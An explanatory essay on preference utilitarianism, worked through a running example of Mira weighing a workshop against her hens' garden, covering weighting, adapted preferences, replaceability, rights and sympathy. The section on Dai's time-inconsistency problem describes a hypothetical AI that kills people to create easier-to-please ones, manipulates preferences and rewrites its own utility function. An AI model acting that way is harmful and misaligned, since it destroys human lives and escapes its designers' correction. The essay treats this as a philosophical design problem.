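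Hens have nothing to bargain with, since Mira can dig up their garden without their agreement and they can't punish her for it. Someone born in 2200 has even less power over Mira, because nothing that person does can help or harm anyone alive today. If weights depend on bargaining power, animals and future people therefore get none in their own right, and are protected only if one of the bargainers cares about them. In Mira's case, the animals would get no weight, leaving the human total of +0.6. If the neighbour were also her landlord and had three times her weight, the total would be 1.0 − 1.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, and she would keep the garden to please him.

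Harsanyi's observer can't settle whose preferences count. She would hardly agree to give hens nothing if she might turn out to be one, but we have to decide first whether she might. With an equal chance of being any of the three humans, she expects to gain 0.2 from the workshop. If we add the dog and the ten hens, keeping the chances equal and using the table's units, she expects to lose 2.9/14 ≈ 0.21. Someone who favours weighting by power could make her chance of being each agent proportional to its power, and she would then endorse those weights. Her equal chances amount to equal weights, so they can't also be the argument for them. The veil can still make the decision vivid, since people who picture themselves as the hen may no longer be willing to ignore it. That is a reason of a kind, though it won't persuade anyone who sees no point in picturing it.

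### The separateness of persons

Some philosophers would object to Mira's sum even if she had the right units. Rawls wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the same person suffers and benefits. Utilitarians reason the same way about a whole society, where the person who suffers may get nothing in return. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) examines several versions of this objection.

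Robert Nozick's version is that a person we sacrifice for the benefit of others gets no greater good in exchange, and his is the only life he has. Chappell and Meissner reply that the people who would benefit also have only one life each. If nobody ever had to bear a loss without compensation, every individual could veto any policy that left them worse off, and we could not tax the rich to help the poor. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a veto, but it doesn't show that an uncompensated loss matters no more than one for which the same person is later compensated. Mira could give uncompensated losses extra importance in V.

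Another worry is that adding up preferences makes people interchangeable. Suppose two people have swallowed poison and there is enough antidote for only one. A utilitarian who feels indifferent about which of them to save, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens, seems to have missed something. Chappell and Meissner argue that utilitarians can instead value each person separately and feel torn between the two, just as someone who burns one painting to save five others can regret losing that particular painting. Mira's formula also has a separate entry for the neighbour. If she builds, the positive total doesn't cancel his loss, and she may still owe him an apology.

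The problem is hardest when it involves small benefits to many people. In an example by Scanlon, Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room, and the station can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that a great many people are enjoying. Most of us would interrupt the match however many people were watching. But if we simply add up preferences, enough viewers will outweigh Jones, just as enough paperclip maximisers would outweigh humanity.

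Parfit suggests that we should help Jones because he is so much worse off than the viewers. On this view, we can still add preferences across people as long as we give extra weight to the badly off. But if that weight is finite, enough viewers would still outweigh Jones. Chappell and Meissner suggest that our intuitions are unreliable here because nobody can really imagine the difference between a million people and a billion.

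Parfit also argues against ignoring small benefits. Imagine a community of just over a million people. For each member in turn, we can either give that person one more year of life or give everyone else one more minute. If we always choose the minutes, each person gains more than a million minutes, which is about two years. Always choosing the year gives each person only one year, so it leaves everyone worse off.

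Chappell and Meissner infer that the minutes are also better when the choice comes up only once, because the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others. A critic can reject this inference. When the choice comes up a million times, the people who lose a year are compensated with minutes from the other choices, but when it comes up only once, the person who loses a year gets nothing in return.

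Mira's hens raise the same issue on a smaller scale. No hen loses more than 0.3, and Mira gains 1.0. She would build if she went by the largest individual stake, but not if she added up the stakes of all the humans and animals, which come to −2.9. A middle position is to add up smaller losses only when each is comparable in size to the largest stake. A loss of 0.3 looks large enough to compare with a gain of 1.0, unlike a football fan's pleasure compared with an hour of agony. But this assumes that a hen's unit is as big as Mira's. If it were a hundredth of the size, each hen's stake would be closer to a football fan's.

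## Agents and preferences that the choice itself creates or changes

So far Mira has assumed that everyone in her table exists, and wants the same things, whether she builds or not. Suppose she can persuade the neighbour to favour the workshop. His −0.6 then becomes +0.6, and the sum for the three humans rises from 0.6 to 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8. Showing him that the building won't shade his tomatoes would only help him reach his informed preference, but hypnotising him could raise the sum by the same amount.

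The table compares persuading him and building the workshop with leaving him alone and keeping the garden. The figure of 1.8 comes from judging both outcomes by the preferences he would have after the persuasion. Mira could instead judge both by the preferences he has now, or judge each by the preferences he would have in it. If he would like the workshop after the persuasion as much as he likes the garden without it, the last method gives him an entry of zero.

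| Which of the neighbour's preferences count | His entry | Human sum |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has now | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Those he would have after the persuasion | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| In each outcome, those he would have there | 0 | +1.2 |

Choices that affect who exists raise a further difficulty, because the arbitrary zeros of the utility scales no longer always cancel when totals are compared. Suppose a chick will hatch only if Mira keeps the garden. Adding five to every value on the chick's utility scale then raises the garden's total by five but doesn't change the workshop's. Mira therefore has to decide how satisfied a new creature must be before its existence adds to the sum.

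### Dai's three utility functions

In 2007, a contributor to an online forum for utilitarians asked whether it wouldn't be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. Wei Dai developed the question in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010) by imagining a superintelligent AI whose designers want it to be a preference utilitarian and have to tell it whose preferences to add up.

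If an AI is told to count the preferences of everyone who exists at any time in a possible history of the world, it might kill everybody alive today and create people who are easier to please. The victims' preferences would still count, but enough new people could outweigh them. Suppose three people would score 5 each if the AI left them alone, for a total of 15. If it kills them, they score −20 each, but it can then create eight people who score 10 each. The total is then −60 + 80 = 20, which is more than 15, so the AI kills them. It might also persuade people to be content with the world as it is.

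The designers could avoid this by telling the AI to count only those who exist when it makes a decision. The eight possible people would then have no say. But people are born and die, so the AI's standard would keep changing. Suppose everyone alive today wants a certain forest to stand for two hundred years, and everyone alive in eighty years will want to fell it. The AI would protect the forest now and fell it later, even if it had learned nothing new about forests.

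An AI that can modify itself would foresee this. Felling the forest is bad by the preferences that count today, so the AI's best move is to rewrite its utility function so that only the people alive at that moment ever count. Its standard would then be stable, but those people's wishes would govern the rest of history. Dai doubts that a utilitarian would want this. Mira could do the same on a small scale with a covenant that forbids all later owners of her land to dig up the garden.

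### Replies to Dai

In the discussion of Dai's post, Mitchell Porter objected that only a badly programmed AI would rewrite itself in this way. A function that changes over time differs from one frozen at a single moment, so it is unclear what maximising the "current" function means. The designers could, for instance, write a single permanent function that scores each year's events by the preferences of the people alive in that year. An AI with this goal would have no reason to stop its later self from felling the forest. But it would have a reason to fill every future year with people who are easy to please, which was the original problem.

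Another commenter, wedrifid, was happy with the frozen standard. Many people alive now care about those who will come later, so an AI that served only present people would still give future people some weight. Present people may also care what future people are like, and if so the AI would not just create whoever was easiest to satisfy. This answers the charge that a frozen standard ignores the future well. But future people would be like hens that have no weight of their own and depend on human goodwill. If someone had frozen the standard in 1700, the wishes of many people who saw nothing wrong with slavery would still be in force.

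The economist Robin Hanson would consider widening the group to every creature that has ever existed or ever could. He thinks any narrower rule may be a slippery slope, on which we begin by ignoring possible creatures, go on to ignore future ones and animals, and end up counting only ourselves and our friends. But every logically possible utility function has an exact opposite, so if all of them have equal weight, the sum is always zero. Hanson accepted that such a rule could not decide anything by itself. He would break the tie by creating the creatures that existing creatures want to exist and then satisfying those creatures' preferences, which still gives existing creatures a special role.

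It is also unclear who has preferences at a given moment. One commenter imagined an AI freezing a dying man to save him. While frozen, he would have no current preferences, so an AI that counted only current preferences could disregard him.

### Changing the world or changing the preference

We can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. The second method is sometimes acceptable. Zinke describes a teenager, Ann, who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons could improve. If her parents want her preferences to be satisfied, they should try to interest her in something else. Years later, Ann wants to spend her honeymoon with Ben in the mountains, but he wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip and insist on going together, so they can both be satisfied only if one of them comes to prefer the other's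 destination.

Ann may also want nobody to interfere with her ambitions, but a sufficiently thorough manipulator could remove that wish before changing the ambitions. Zinke's general method is to start with the highest-order preference that the change would violate and work down. It fails only for a preference that refers to itself, such as the wish that nobody change any of one's preferences, including this one. Even then, enough satisfaction elsewhere could make up for the violation.

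Zinke then imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. Connecting everyone to the machine would maximise their preference satisfaction, but most people would refuse. Zinke considers the rule that we should satisfy people's actual preferences and change them only if we can't satisfy them. But she sees no way to justify this rule by preference satisfaction alone, because the natural reasons for it are about autonomy and being the author of one's own wishes.

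Mira isn't restricted to preference satisfaction, so she could include autonomy in V. The preference term might still favour hypnotising the neighbour, though, and V would have to outweigh it each time. She might do better to ask whether satisfaction she manufactures should count at all.

Dietz (2023) reports in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* that the philosopher Brian Barry suggested one can favour making desires satisfied but be neutral about creating new desires and satisfying them. Parfit's example of an addictive drug supports this view. Someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, and gives you a lifetime's supply. You will satisfy thousands of strong desires, but you hardly seem to have gained anything.

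The disagreement is partly about what has value. Van Weelden (2019), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, distinguishes valuing the thing a person wants from valuing the combination of her wanting it and it coming about. If the combination has value, we can create more value by creating wants that are satisfied. The philosopher Christoph Fehige asks whether we would do Kate a favour by painting the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and giving her a pill that makes her want it to be red. Someone who values only what Kate already wants can say no.

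On the other hand, introducing a friend to a dish or hobby she will come to love seems to benefit her, even if she had no desire for it before. Barry's view also doesn't easily explain why death is bad for a carefree teenager with no particular plans. Most of what the teenager would miss is the satisfaction of desires he doesn't have yet.

Dietz argues that every way of making Barry's view precise has serious problems. Suppose a hypnotist is going to make a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Once she wants the book, getting it is good for her, so we can't disregard a desire just because someone implanted it. A bystander who knows about the plan would also benefit her by ordering the book in advance, so we can't disregard future desires either. If we did, a young man who cares nothing about his old age would have no reason to save for it.

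In one version, the answer depends on who is choosing. The hypnotist must ignore the desire because it will exist only if he creates it, while the bystander must count it. Dietz finds it strange that how well a woman's life goes should depend on who evaluates it. This is a strong objection to a theory of wellbeing, but Mira only needs a rule about what to consider when choosing. She would count the neighbour's −0.6 when deciding whether to hypnotise him, and his +0.6 if somebody else had already done it. Unfortunately, she would also have to count +0.6 once she had hypnotised him herself, so her standard would change over time, like that of Dai's AI.

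The same question arises when a choice would replace an existing person's preferences. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a case of Arneson's, in which he is happily married to Sam and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him lose interest in all of them and spend his days contentedly reading about science, and he would have more satisfaction over his lifetime. If only the lifetime total matters, he should take the pill, however much the prospect appals him. The essay argues that taking it against his wishes would be worse for him, because it would sacrifice what he cares about for cares he would otherwise never have. It also points out that replacing a person's desires with more satisfying ones has the same structure as killing someone and creating a happier person instead.

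### Creating a contented agent

Fehige answers both kinds of exchange with antifrustrationism, the view that a satisfied preference is no better than no preference, while a frustrated one is worse. On this view, Kate gains nothing from wishing for a red tree and getting one. Creating a person and satisfying her preferences also does no good, except through the effects on others.

Suppose we can create an agent with a hundred equally strong preferences. The table shows what creating it would add to the total on four views. The last view adds h, the value of any happiness in the agent's life.

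| View | All satisfied | 99 satisfied, 1 frustrated | All frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction minus frustration | +100 | +98 | −100 |
| Antifrustrationism | 0 | −1 | −100 |
| Count only agents who exist whatever we choose | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Antifrustrationism plus the value of happiness | h | h − 1 | h − 100 |

If we count satisfaction minus frustration, we can increase the total without limit by creating contented agents, and whoever can multiply fastest will benefit. Antifrustrationism avoids this by setting the zero of everyone's scale at perfect satisfaction. It follows, as Fehige acknowledges, that the best possible life is no better for someone than never having existed, and that a life with a single unfulfilled wish is worse. Dietz expects few people to accept this. Leaving out agents whose existence depends on the choice isn't adequate either, because we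 would then have no reason to avoid creating someone whose every desire we know will be frustrated.

Antifrustrationism also allows some tampering. If Mira deletes the neighbour's dislike of the workshop and then builds it, he has no frustrated preference, so she has avoided a loss of 0.6. The view rules out only her claim to a further gain from making him like the workshop. A defender could answer that his old preference remains frustrated after he has lost it, but then abandoned preferences would have to count in general.

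### The debit view and replaceability

Singer adopted a similar idea to explain why it is wrong to kill one person and create another. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, traces the argument through the three editions of *Practical Ethics*. Singer held that animals with no awareness of their own future are replaceable, meaning that killing one painlessly can be permissible if we create another whose life will be at least as good as the rest of the first one's would have been. He later accepted that the same holds for humans at a similar mental level, such as newborn babies. He thought persons were different because killing them frustrates a desire to go on living.

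The legal philosopher Herbert Hart objected to this argument that if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, new preferences created to replace that desire should be able to outweigh it too. Singer replied that creating a preference is like entering a debit in a ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. Nobody makes himself thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. On this view, satisfying a new person's desires can't make up for frustrating the desire of the person we killed.

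In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) replied to critics by narrowing the conclusion he drew from this. He argued that creating a being whose life is just as good does not by itself make it good to kill one that wants to live, though the killing might be justifiable if the replacement's life would be much better. He also admitted that the debit view had problems, and had become more open to the idea that some things are good whatever anyone prefers.

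McMahan thinks the thirst example is misleading. We want water on the condition that we are going to stay alive, but other desires, such as the desire to finish a novel or see one's children grow up, give us a reason to stay alive. Williams called these categorical desires. Everyone starts life without any, and McMahan argues that if developing them made us worse off and satisfying them only made up for that, then on a preference theory no life could contain anything positively good, so a life could only be bad or neutral. Wanting things we don't yet have may also be part of a good life. McMahan quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that lacking some of what we want is "an indispensable part of happiness".

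Singer tried to avoid the conclusion that having children is wrong by adding happiness and other goods that don't depend on preferences, as in the last row of the table. McMahan replies that this reopens Hart's gap. Suppose each new life would contain happiness worth 60 and frustration worth 10, for a net gain of 50. If killing an existing person is a loss of 160, counting both her desire to live and her future happiness, then creating four new people outweighs it with a gain of 200. Singer could insist that no amount of happiness outweighs a frustrated preference, but then the 10 units of frustration would make it wrong to have the child. Anyone who adds up all gains and losses will find it hard to permit having children without sometimes permitting replacement.

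McMahan thinks Singer's later conversion to hedonism makes little difference, because both preferences and pleasures can be replaced if we aim at the largest total, and neither can be if we count only effects on those who will exist whatever we do.

McMahan holds that there is a reason to create a contented person, but a weaker one than the reason to give the same benefit to someone who already has an interest in it. Saving a woman of 20 who would then live to 80 and creating someone who would live to 60 would both add sixty years of good life, but few people think the reasons are equally strong. The strength of a being's interest in its future depends on how good that future would be and how closely its present mind is connected to its later one, so an adult has a strong interest and a newborn baby only a weak one. Because the reasons to create enough new people could still outweigh one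 adult's interest in living, McMahan also relies on a moral constraint against killing, which cannot be derived from a utilitarian sum.

Suppose Mira could painlessly kill all ten hens and replace them with a breed that would like a small yard as much as her hens like the garden. If she judges each outcome by the preferences of the hens who exist in it, the hens' −3.0 disappears. Her total for the humans, the dog and the hens rises from −2.9 to +0.1, so she builds. Singer's argument would permit this only if hens have no preferences about the future. He has come to think that animals anticipate the future to different degrees, and he cites studies of scrub jays that appear to anticipate it. If killing each hen frustrated an interest in living worth just over 0.01, the total would be negative again.

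### Preferences people abandon or adapt

People's preferences also change on their own. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, asks what we should do about preferences that someone used to have about the present. Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't care whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling, but now she would mildly like him to sell. If her old preference had a strength of 5 and her new one has a strength of 2, counting both equally means that Tom should keep the house, even though she now prefers that he sell it.

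The problem gets worse if a preference counts for more the longer someone has held it, as it would under Oesterheld's formula, which adds up every structure at every time step. A wish that the sister held for twenty years could then outweigh almost anything she has wanted since. At the extreme, giving past preferences full weight could favour a world where everyone is dead but everything they had wanted exists, over a world of living people who have what they want.

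If we ignored past preferences because satisfying them gives nobody any pleasure, we would also have to ignore the friend's wish for the diary to stay unread. Parfit suggests that many preferences are conditional on their own persistence. A wish to go swimming tomorrow normally lapses if by tomorrow you would rather stay at home, and the sister's wish about the house may have been like that. But someone may want to give money to Oxfam next year even if by then he has become too selfish to want to, and a dying man's wishes about his estate are not conditional on his still having them after his death. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds no utilitarian reason for giving such unconditional wishes less weight than their strength warrants. He considers judging each preference on its merits, which would mean that satisfying different preferences produces different kinds of value.

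Sometimes people adapt their preferences to what they can get. A woman whom employers keep out of engineering may come to want only the jobs that are open to her, much as Ann may come to love painting after giving up on singing. We might want to exclude the woman's preference because of how it arose. But once she has it, satisfying it still seems to make her better off, as Dietz says of implanted desires.

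Voorhoeve proposes judging people's welfare by their extended preferences, which cover what kind of preferences to have as well as what circumstances to live in. Ann might be glad to become someone who loves painting, while the woman might hate the thought of no longer minding her exclusion. It matters when we ask them, because each may approve of the change after it happens, as people attached to Zinke's machine presumably would.

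Mira's neighbour may adapt too. Suppose his loss from the noise of the saw would be 0.6 in the first year and 0.1 in each of the next four, as he got used to it. The average is (0.6 + 4 × 0.1)/5 = 0.2, so his entry changes from −0.6 to −0.2 and the human sum rises to +1.0. Mira can reasonably use the smaller loss if he would be glad to stop noticing the saw. But if he moved there for the birdsong and would hate to become someone who no longer misses it, she has a reason to stay with −0.6.

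## Combining others' preferences with self-interest and other values

Even with every entry settled, Mira may give her own wishes more weight than anyone else's, and she may care about things that nobody in her table wants. Suppose she goes back to the original entries, gives each animal a weight of 0.2 and leaves out the irrigation controller. The others' total is then:

−0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.5 − 3.0) = −1.1

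The workshop is worth +1.0 to her. Her choice depends on how her standards combine these two numbers.

| How Mira combines them | What she compares | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, with others at half weight | 1.0 − 0.55 = +0.45 | Workshop |
| Sum, with others at full weight | 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1 | Garden |
| Others' preferences take strict priority | −1.1 | Garden |
| Her own interest takes strict priority | +1.0 | Workshop |
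| A constraint against breaking her promise to keep the garden | Only the garden is allowed | Garden |
| Separate private and ethical rankings | +1.0 and −0.1 | Unsettled |

### The weighted sum

If her own interest has weight 1, the general formula gives the workshop an advantage of:

1.0 − 1.1λ + V

With no other values, she builds if λ is below 1.0/1.1 ≈ 0.91, so she can care about others almost as much as herself and still build. If she also values the old trees on the plot for their own sake, and losing them counts as −0.3, the limit falls to 0.7/1.1 ≈ 0.64.

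Edgeworth proposed much the same formula in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He imagined two bargainers who each have some sympathy for the other. In a calm moment, one of them tries to maximise P + λΠ, where P is her own utility, Π is the other person's, and λ is her "coefficient of effective sympathy". The other tries to maximise Π + μP, where μ is the other's coefficient. As the coefficients rise, the range of bargains the two people might settle on narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility.

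The example of Mira and her neighbour illustrates this if we add a third option, a smaller workshop with thick walls. Each cell shows Mira's score for an option, then her neighbour's, compared with keeping the garden.

| Option | No sympathy | Both coefficients 0.5 | Both coefficients 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full workshop | 1.0, −0.6 | 0.7, −0.1 | 0.55, 0.15 |
| Small, quiet workshop | 0.7, −0.1 | 0.65, 0.25 | 0.625, 0.425 |
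| Garden | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without sympathy, any move from one option to another makes one of them worse off. With sympathy at 0.5, both prefer the small workshop to the garden, so they can rule out the garden. At 0.75, the small workshop is the first choice of both, so they no longer need to bargain.

Edgeworth thought most people of his time were somewhere between egoists and utilitarians. For such a person, a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction", and the fraction shrinks with social distance. Mira's formula has only one λ, so to follow him she would need a separate coefficient for each agent. If these were 0.9 for her dog, 0.5 for the neighbour and the hens, and 0.1 for the stranger, the others' total would rise from −1.1 to −0.67, and she would build. She should keep these coefficients separate from the moral weights, because she can care less about a stranger than about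 her neighbour without thinking the stranger matters less.

Her everyday behaviour may also be a poor guide to λ. Edgeworth pointed out that a sincere utilitarian might pursue her own interests for long stretches, just as a student proving a theorem does better not to think constantly about the conclusion. His test was whether she would deliberately sacrifice her own greatest happiness for that of others in a calm moment.

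In the 1970s, the economist Gary Becker modelled altruism in families by letting a person's utility depend on a relative's consumption as well as her own. Suppose Mira and her sister have £100 between them, and Mira's utility is:

U = ln(Mira's spending) + 0.25 × ln(her sister's spending)

The logarithm means that each extra pound matters less the more someone already has. This is Edgeworth's formula with λ at 0.25, and its value is highest when Mira spends £80 and her sister £20. If Mira starts with £90, she gives her sister £10. If the government takes £5 from Mira and gives it to her sister, Mira gives £5 less, and both end up with the same amounts as before. This prediction assumes that Mira cares only about how much her sister has to spend and gets no satisfaction from giving.

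Tomasik suggests another way to set the balance. In a conversation in 2013, he said that he might give a quarter of his time, effort and trade-offs to a thoroughgoing preference view and let his own values decide the rest. He was speaking tentatively, and about population ethics, but Mira could use the same split for her workshop. The preference view counts her equally with the others, so it scores the workshop at −0.1. If her own values consist only of her own interest, the combined score is:

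0.25 × (−0.1) + 0.75 × 1.0 = +0.725

This is the same as setting λ at 0.25. But that weight means little until she has put the two views on a common scale, because doubling every number in the preference view would double its influence.

She could avoid that problem by instead following the preference view in one decision out of four. Then she would have to choose which decisions those were, and they might conflict with her other decisions, as when she plants shrubs for the hens on Monday and digs them up during the rest of the week.

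### Priorities and constraints

Under a strict priority, Mira compares the options on one value first and uses her other values only to break ties. If other agents' preferences come first, she would keep the garden however much the workshop is worth to her, even if the other agents' total were only −0.001. Exact ties are rare, so the second value would rarely affect her choice.

Strict priority also violates the Continuity condition from expected utility theory. Suppose the best outcome gives Mira a workshop that harms nobody, the middle one is the garden, and the worst is a workshop that lowers the others' total by 1.1. Any lottery with a tiny chance of the worst outcome has a negative expected total for the others, so she prefers the garden. Continuity requires some lottery between the best and the worst to be exactly as good as the garden, but no such lottery exists, so no single utility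 function can represent her choices. She could also hardly ever drive to the shop for nails, because every journey carries a small risk to someone else.

Tomasik discusses a person who says he would not accept one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. If we counted this as an infinite preference, it would outweigh everyone else's finite preferences combined. Tomasik would treat it as extremely strong but finite. Mira could use a milder kind of priority, putting her basic needs first, then the preferences of others, and then her own comforts. The workshop would come first if it were her livelihood and last if it were for a hobby.

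A constraint removes some options before Mira adds anything up. If she has promised the neighbour to keep the garden and never breaks promises, she rejects the workshop and picks the best of what remains, perhaps a shed on the patio. A large penalty in V for breaking the promise would often give the same result, but a penalty of 5 is outweighed as soon as the gains exceed 5. And if V counts all broken promises equally, Mira should break hers whenever this would stop two other people from breaking theirs. Most people who take promises seriously would still keep their own. V can reflect this only if it gives extra weight to Mira's own broken promises.

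Risk is also a problem for constraints. A rule against killing cannot forbid every act that might kill someone, because that would rule out driving. If it forbids only acts with a risk of death above one in a million, someone could split a dangerous job into a thousand smaller ones that each fall below the limit. Multiplying the badness of a death by its probability avoids both problems, but it turns the constraint into one more value to weigh against the others.

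### Rights

Many philosophers think that rights limit what we may do in pursuit of a good total, rather than being part of the total. Suppose the workshop would stand partly on the neighbour's land without his agreement, and Mira puts −5 in V for violating his property. With others at full weight, the workshop scores −0.1 before the penalty and −5.1 after it. If twenty-six more strangers would each gain 0.2 from the building, the score becomes +0.1, and she may take his land. A right that enough mild preferences can outweigh gives him little protection. Raising the penalty to a million would prevent this, but then a one in 100,000 chance that her survey is wrong would count as −10 and stop her from building anything near the boundary.

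A right also differs from an interest because its holder can waive it. The neighbour might let Mira use the strip of land in return for a box of tomatoes. The noise would bother him just as much, but she would no longer be violating his property right. She could include the violation in V by describing the outcome as "building there without his consent", but the size of that entry wouldn't be based on any loss to the neighbour.

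But few people would blame Mira for running across his land to pull a child out of a pond. If high enough stakes can override rights, then rights are more like heavy weights than absolute limits. She could keep them as limits with a threshold, crossing a boundary only for a total gain above, say, 100, but it looks arbitrary to forbid the act at 99 and permit it at 101. She could instead let only large individual stakes count against a right, so that the child's life would justify crossing the land and the twenty-six strangers' small gains would not. This seems closest to what most people believe. On this view, a plain sum is wrong about rights, but Mira can still use it to choose among the acts that rights allow.

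### Values without an exchange rate

The weighted sum assumes that Mira can say how much of one value would make up for a loss of another. Critics reply that some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale. Suppose she is torn between the workshop and the old trees. If she valued the two exactly equally, a £50 discount on the timber should make her prefer building. People in her position often remain torn after such a discount. If she does too, neither option is better and they aren't equal either, so her preferences are incomplete and no utility function represents them.

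She could use a range of numbers instead of one. Suppose any value from −0.2 to −0.7 for the trees seems reasonable to her, and λ is 0.5. The workshop's score then lies between −0.25 and +0.25, and she has no settled preference. A discount worth 0.01 shifts the range to between −0.24 and +0.26, so she is still undecided, as the critics would predict. She has a preference when the whole range falls on one side of zero. If she narrowed the trees' range to between −0.2 and −0.4, the score would lie between +0.05 and +0.25, and she would build.

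Incomplete preferences can cost her money. If she can't rank the workshop against the garden, or against the garden plus £50, she might trade the garden and £50 for the workshop, and later trade the workshop for the garden alone. Neither trade looks like a mistake, but she ends up £50 poorer. She can protect herself by refusing to accept anything worse than what she has already given up. Her choices would then depend on her past as well as on the outcomes available.

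Some people also object to the idea of an exchange rate, because they think someone who would sell a friendship doesn't understand friendship. But Mira sometimes works on a Saturday when she could be with her friends. The weights in the formula describe such choices, and she can accept the weights without believing that an hour with a friend is worth a certain number of planks. If she would refuse some offers no matter how large they were, she can treat those refusals as constraints.

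### Separate private and ethical rankings

Harsanyi contrasted the ethical preferences of his impartial observer with the subjective preferences that guide a person's everyday choices. In *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi’s Preference Utilitarianism*, Kaneko and Nzitat (2007) add a third level, following a suggestion by the economist Prasanta Pattanaik. Each person has private preferences about her own life and ethical preferences about everyone's lives, and an imaginary outside observer combines all the ethical preferences into social preferences.

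They assume that an ordinary person forms her ethical preferences with limited knowledge, so Mira works from what she believes the others want, and she may be wrong. Like Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, their theorem about this step assumes that every ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, but its other conditions are weaker. If Mira believes that everyone is indifferent between two prospects, she must be ethically indifferent too. In at least one case where only she gains, her ethical ranking must favour the change.

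Mira's ethical utility is therefore the sum of the utilities of the people she counts positively, herself included, minus the sum of the utilities of those she counts negatively. She may ignore everyone else. If she counts the neighbour positively, resents the stranger and ignores the animals, the workshop's ethical score is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.2.

Kaneko and Nzitat allow this because they want to describe the judgements people actually make. The theorem therefore shows only that her ethical ranking has the form of a sum. Making it benevolent would require further conditions, such as forbidding negative weights. However, Kaneko and Nzitat require more of the outside observer, who must be impartial and have some way to tell when two people's gains are equal.

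Mira still has to decide which of two rankings to follow. Her private ranking favours the workshop by 1.0, while an impartial ethical ranking favours the garden by 0.1. According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen thought Harsanyi's distinction was an advance but pointed out that it provides no basis for choosing when the rankings conflict. Sen proposed ranking the rankings themselves. Someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more" ranks a taste for vegetables above her present taste for lamb, and she may order the vegetarian dish for that reason.

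Mira might likewise think it best to act on her ethical ranking, second best to act on a compromise with λ at 0.5, and worst to act on her private ranking. This ordering would describe her conscience well, including her regret if she settles for the compromise and builds, but we can't predict what she will do from it alone. If she always acts on the ranking she puts first, that ranking is enough to describe her choices; otherwise, we also need an account of when she falls short.

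### Sympathy and commitment

Sen also distinguished two ways of caring about others. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy, because it affects your own welfare. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, your concern is commitment.

Sympathy changes Mira's own entry. If seeing the hens in a bare yard would cause her 0.3 of distress, the workshop is worth only +0.7 to her. Commitment leaves her own entry at +1.0 and affects her decision through λ or V. If she has both, she can count the hens' losses as well as her own distress, because her distress is a separate loss.

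We cannot always tell sympathy from commitment by whether the person benefits. Someone may stop a torturer because torture is wrong and also sleep better afterwards. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the difference lies in the reason that motivates the choice, regardless of the welfare the person expects from it.

### When people sympathise with each other

If the neighbour is also fond of Mira, his disappointment lowers her spirits, which lowers his a little further, and so on. We can extend the equations for Ann and Ben, whose goodwill doubled a gain of 1, to gains and sympathies of any size. Let x₁ and x₂ be what each gains or loses apart from sympathy, and let V₁ and V₂ be their utilities with sympathy included (these have nothing to do with V, Mira's other values). If Mira's sympathy has strength a and the neighbour's has strength b, then:

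V₁ = x₁ + aV₂
V₂ = x₂ + bV₁

Putting the second equation into the first gives V₁ = x₁ + ax₂ + abV₁, so:

V₁ = (x₁ + ax₂) / (1 − ab)
V₂ = (x₂ + bx₁) / (1 − ab)

For positive a and b, this makes sense only if ab is below 1. Each time a feeling passes from Mira to the neighbour and back, it is multiplied by ab, so the total effect is 1 + ab + (ab)² + …. This sum equals 1/(1 − ab) if ab is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise. The formula still gives a number when ab is above 1, but the result is absurd. If a and b are both 2 and Mira gains 1 while the neighbour gains nothing, V₁ is 1/(1 − 4) = −1/3, which would mean that her gain makes her worse off.

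Suppose a and b are both 0.5. The workshop gives Mira x₁ = 1 and the neighbour x₂ = −0.6:

V₁ = (1 − 0.3) / 0.75 ≈ 0.93
V₂ = (−0.6 + 0.5) / 0.75 ≈ −0.13

Their total is 0.8, double the original 0.4. If they were the only ones affected, this would not change the decision, because sympathy of this strength doubles their total for every option. But the stranger and the animals together lose 0.5. Without the sympathy, the total for everyone is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so an impartial Mira keeps the garden. With it, the total is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, so she builds and the hens lose their garden.

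One-sided sympathy has a different effect. If Mira cares about the neighbour at strength 0.5 and he doesn't care about her, V₁ is 0.7 and V₂ is −0.6. Their total falls to 0.1, because his loss now counts one and a half times.

Whether Mira should use the x values or the V values depends partly on the kind of concern her neighbour has for her. On Ng's view, she should include any happiness the neighbour gets from her being happy, but leave out a mere commitment to her success. Edgeworth's P and Π are utilities before any sympathy, so his formula does not count the other person's sympathy.

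### Whether commitment is one more taste

If Mira gives up the workshop for the hens out of commitment, Becker's approach lets us say that she is satisfying a taste for contented hens. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, credits Becker and others with broadening the content of self-interest, but objects that they still treat rationality as pursuing self-interest alone. People can have good reasons to pursue other aims, or to follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals.

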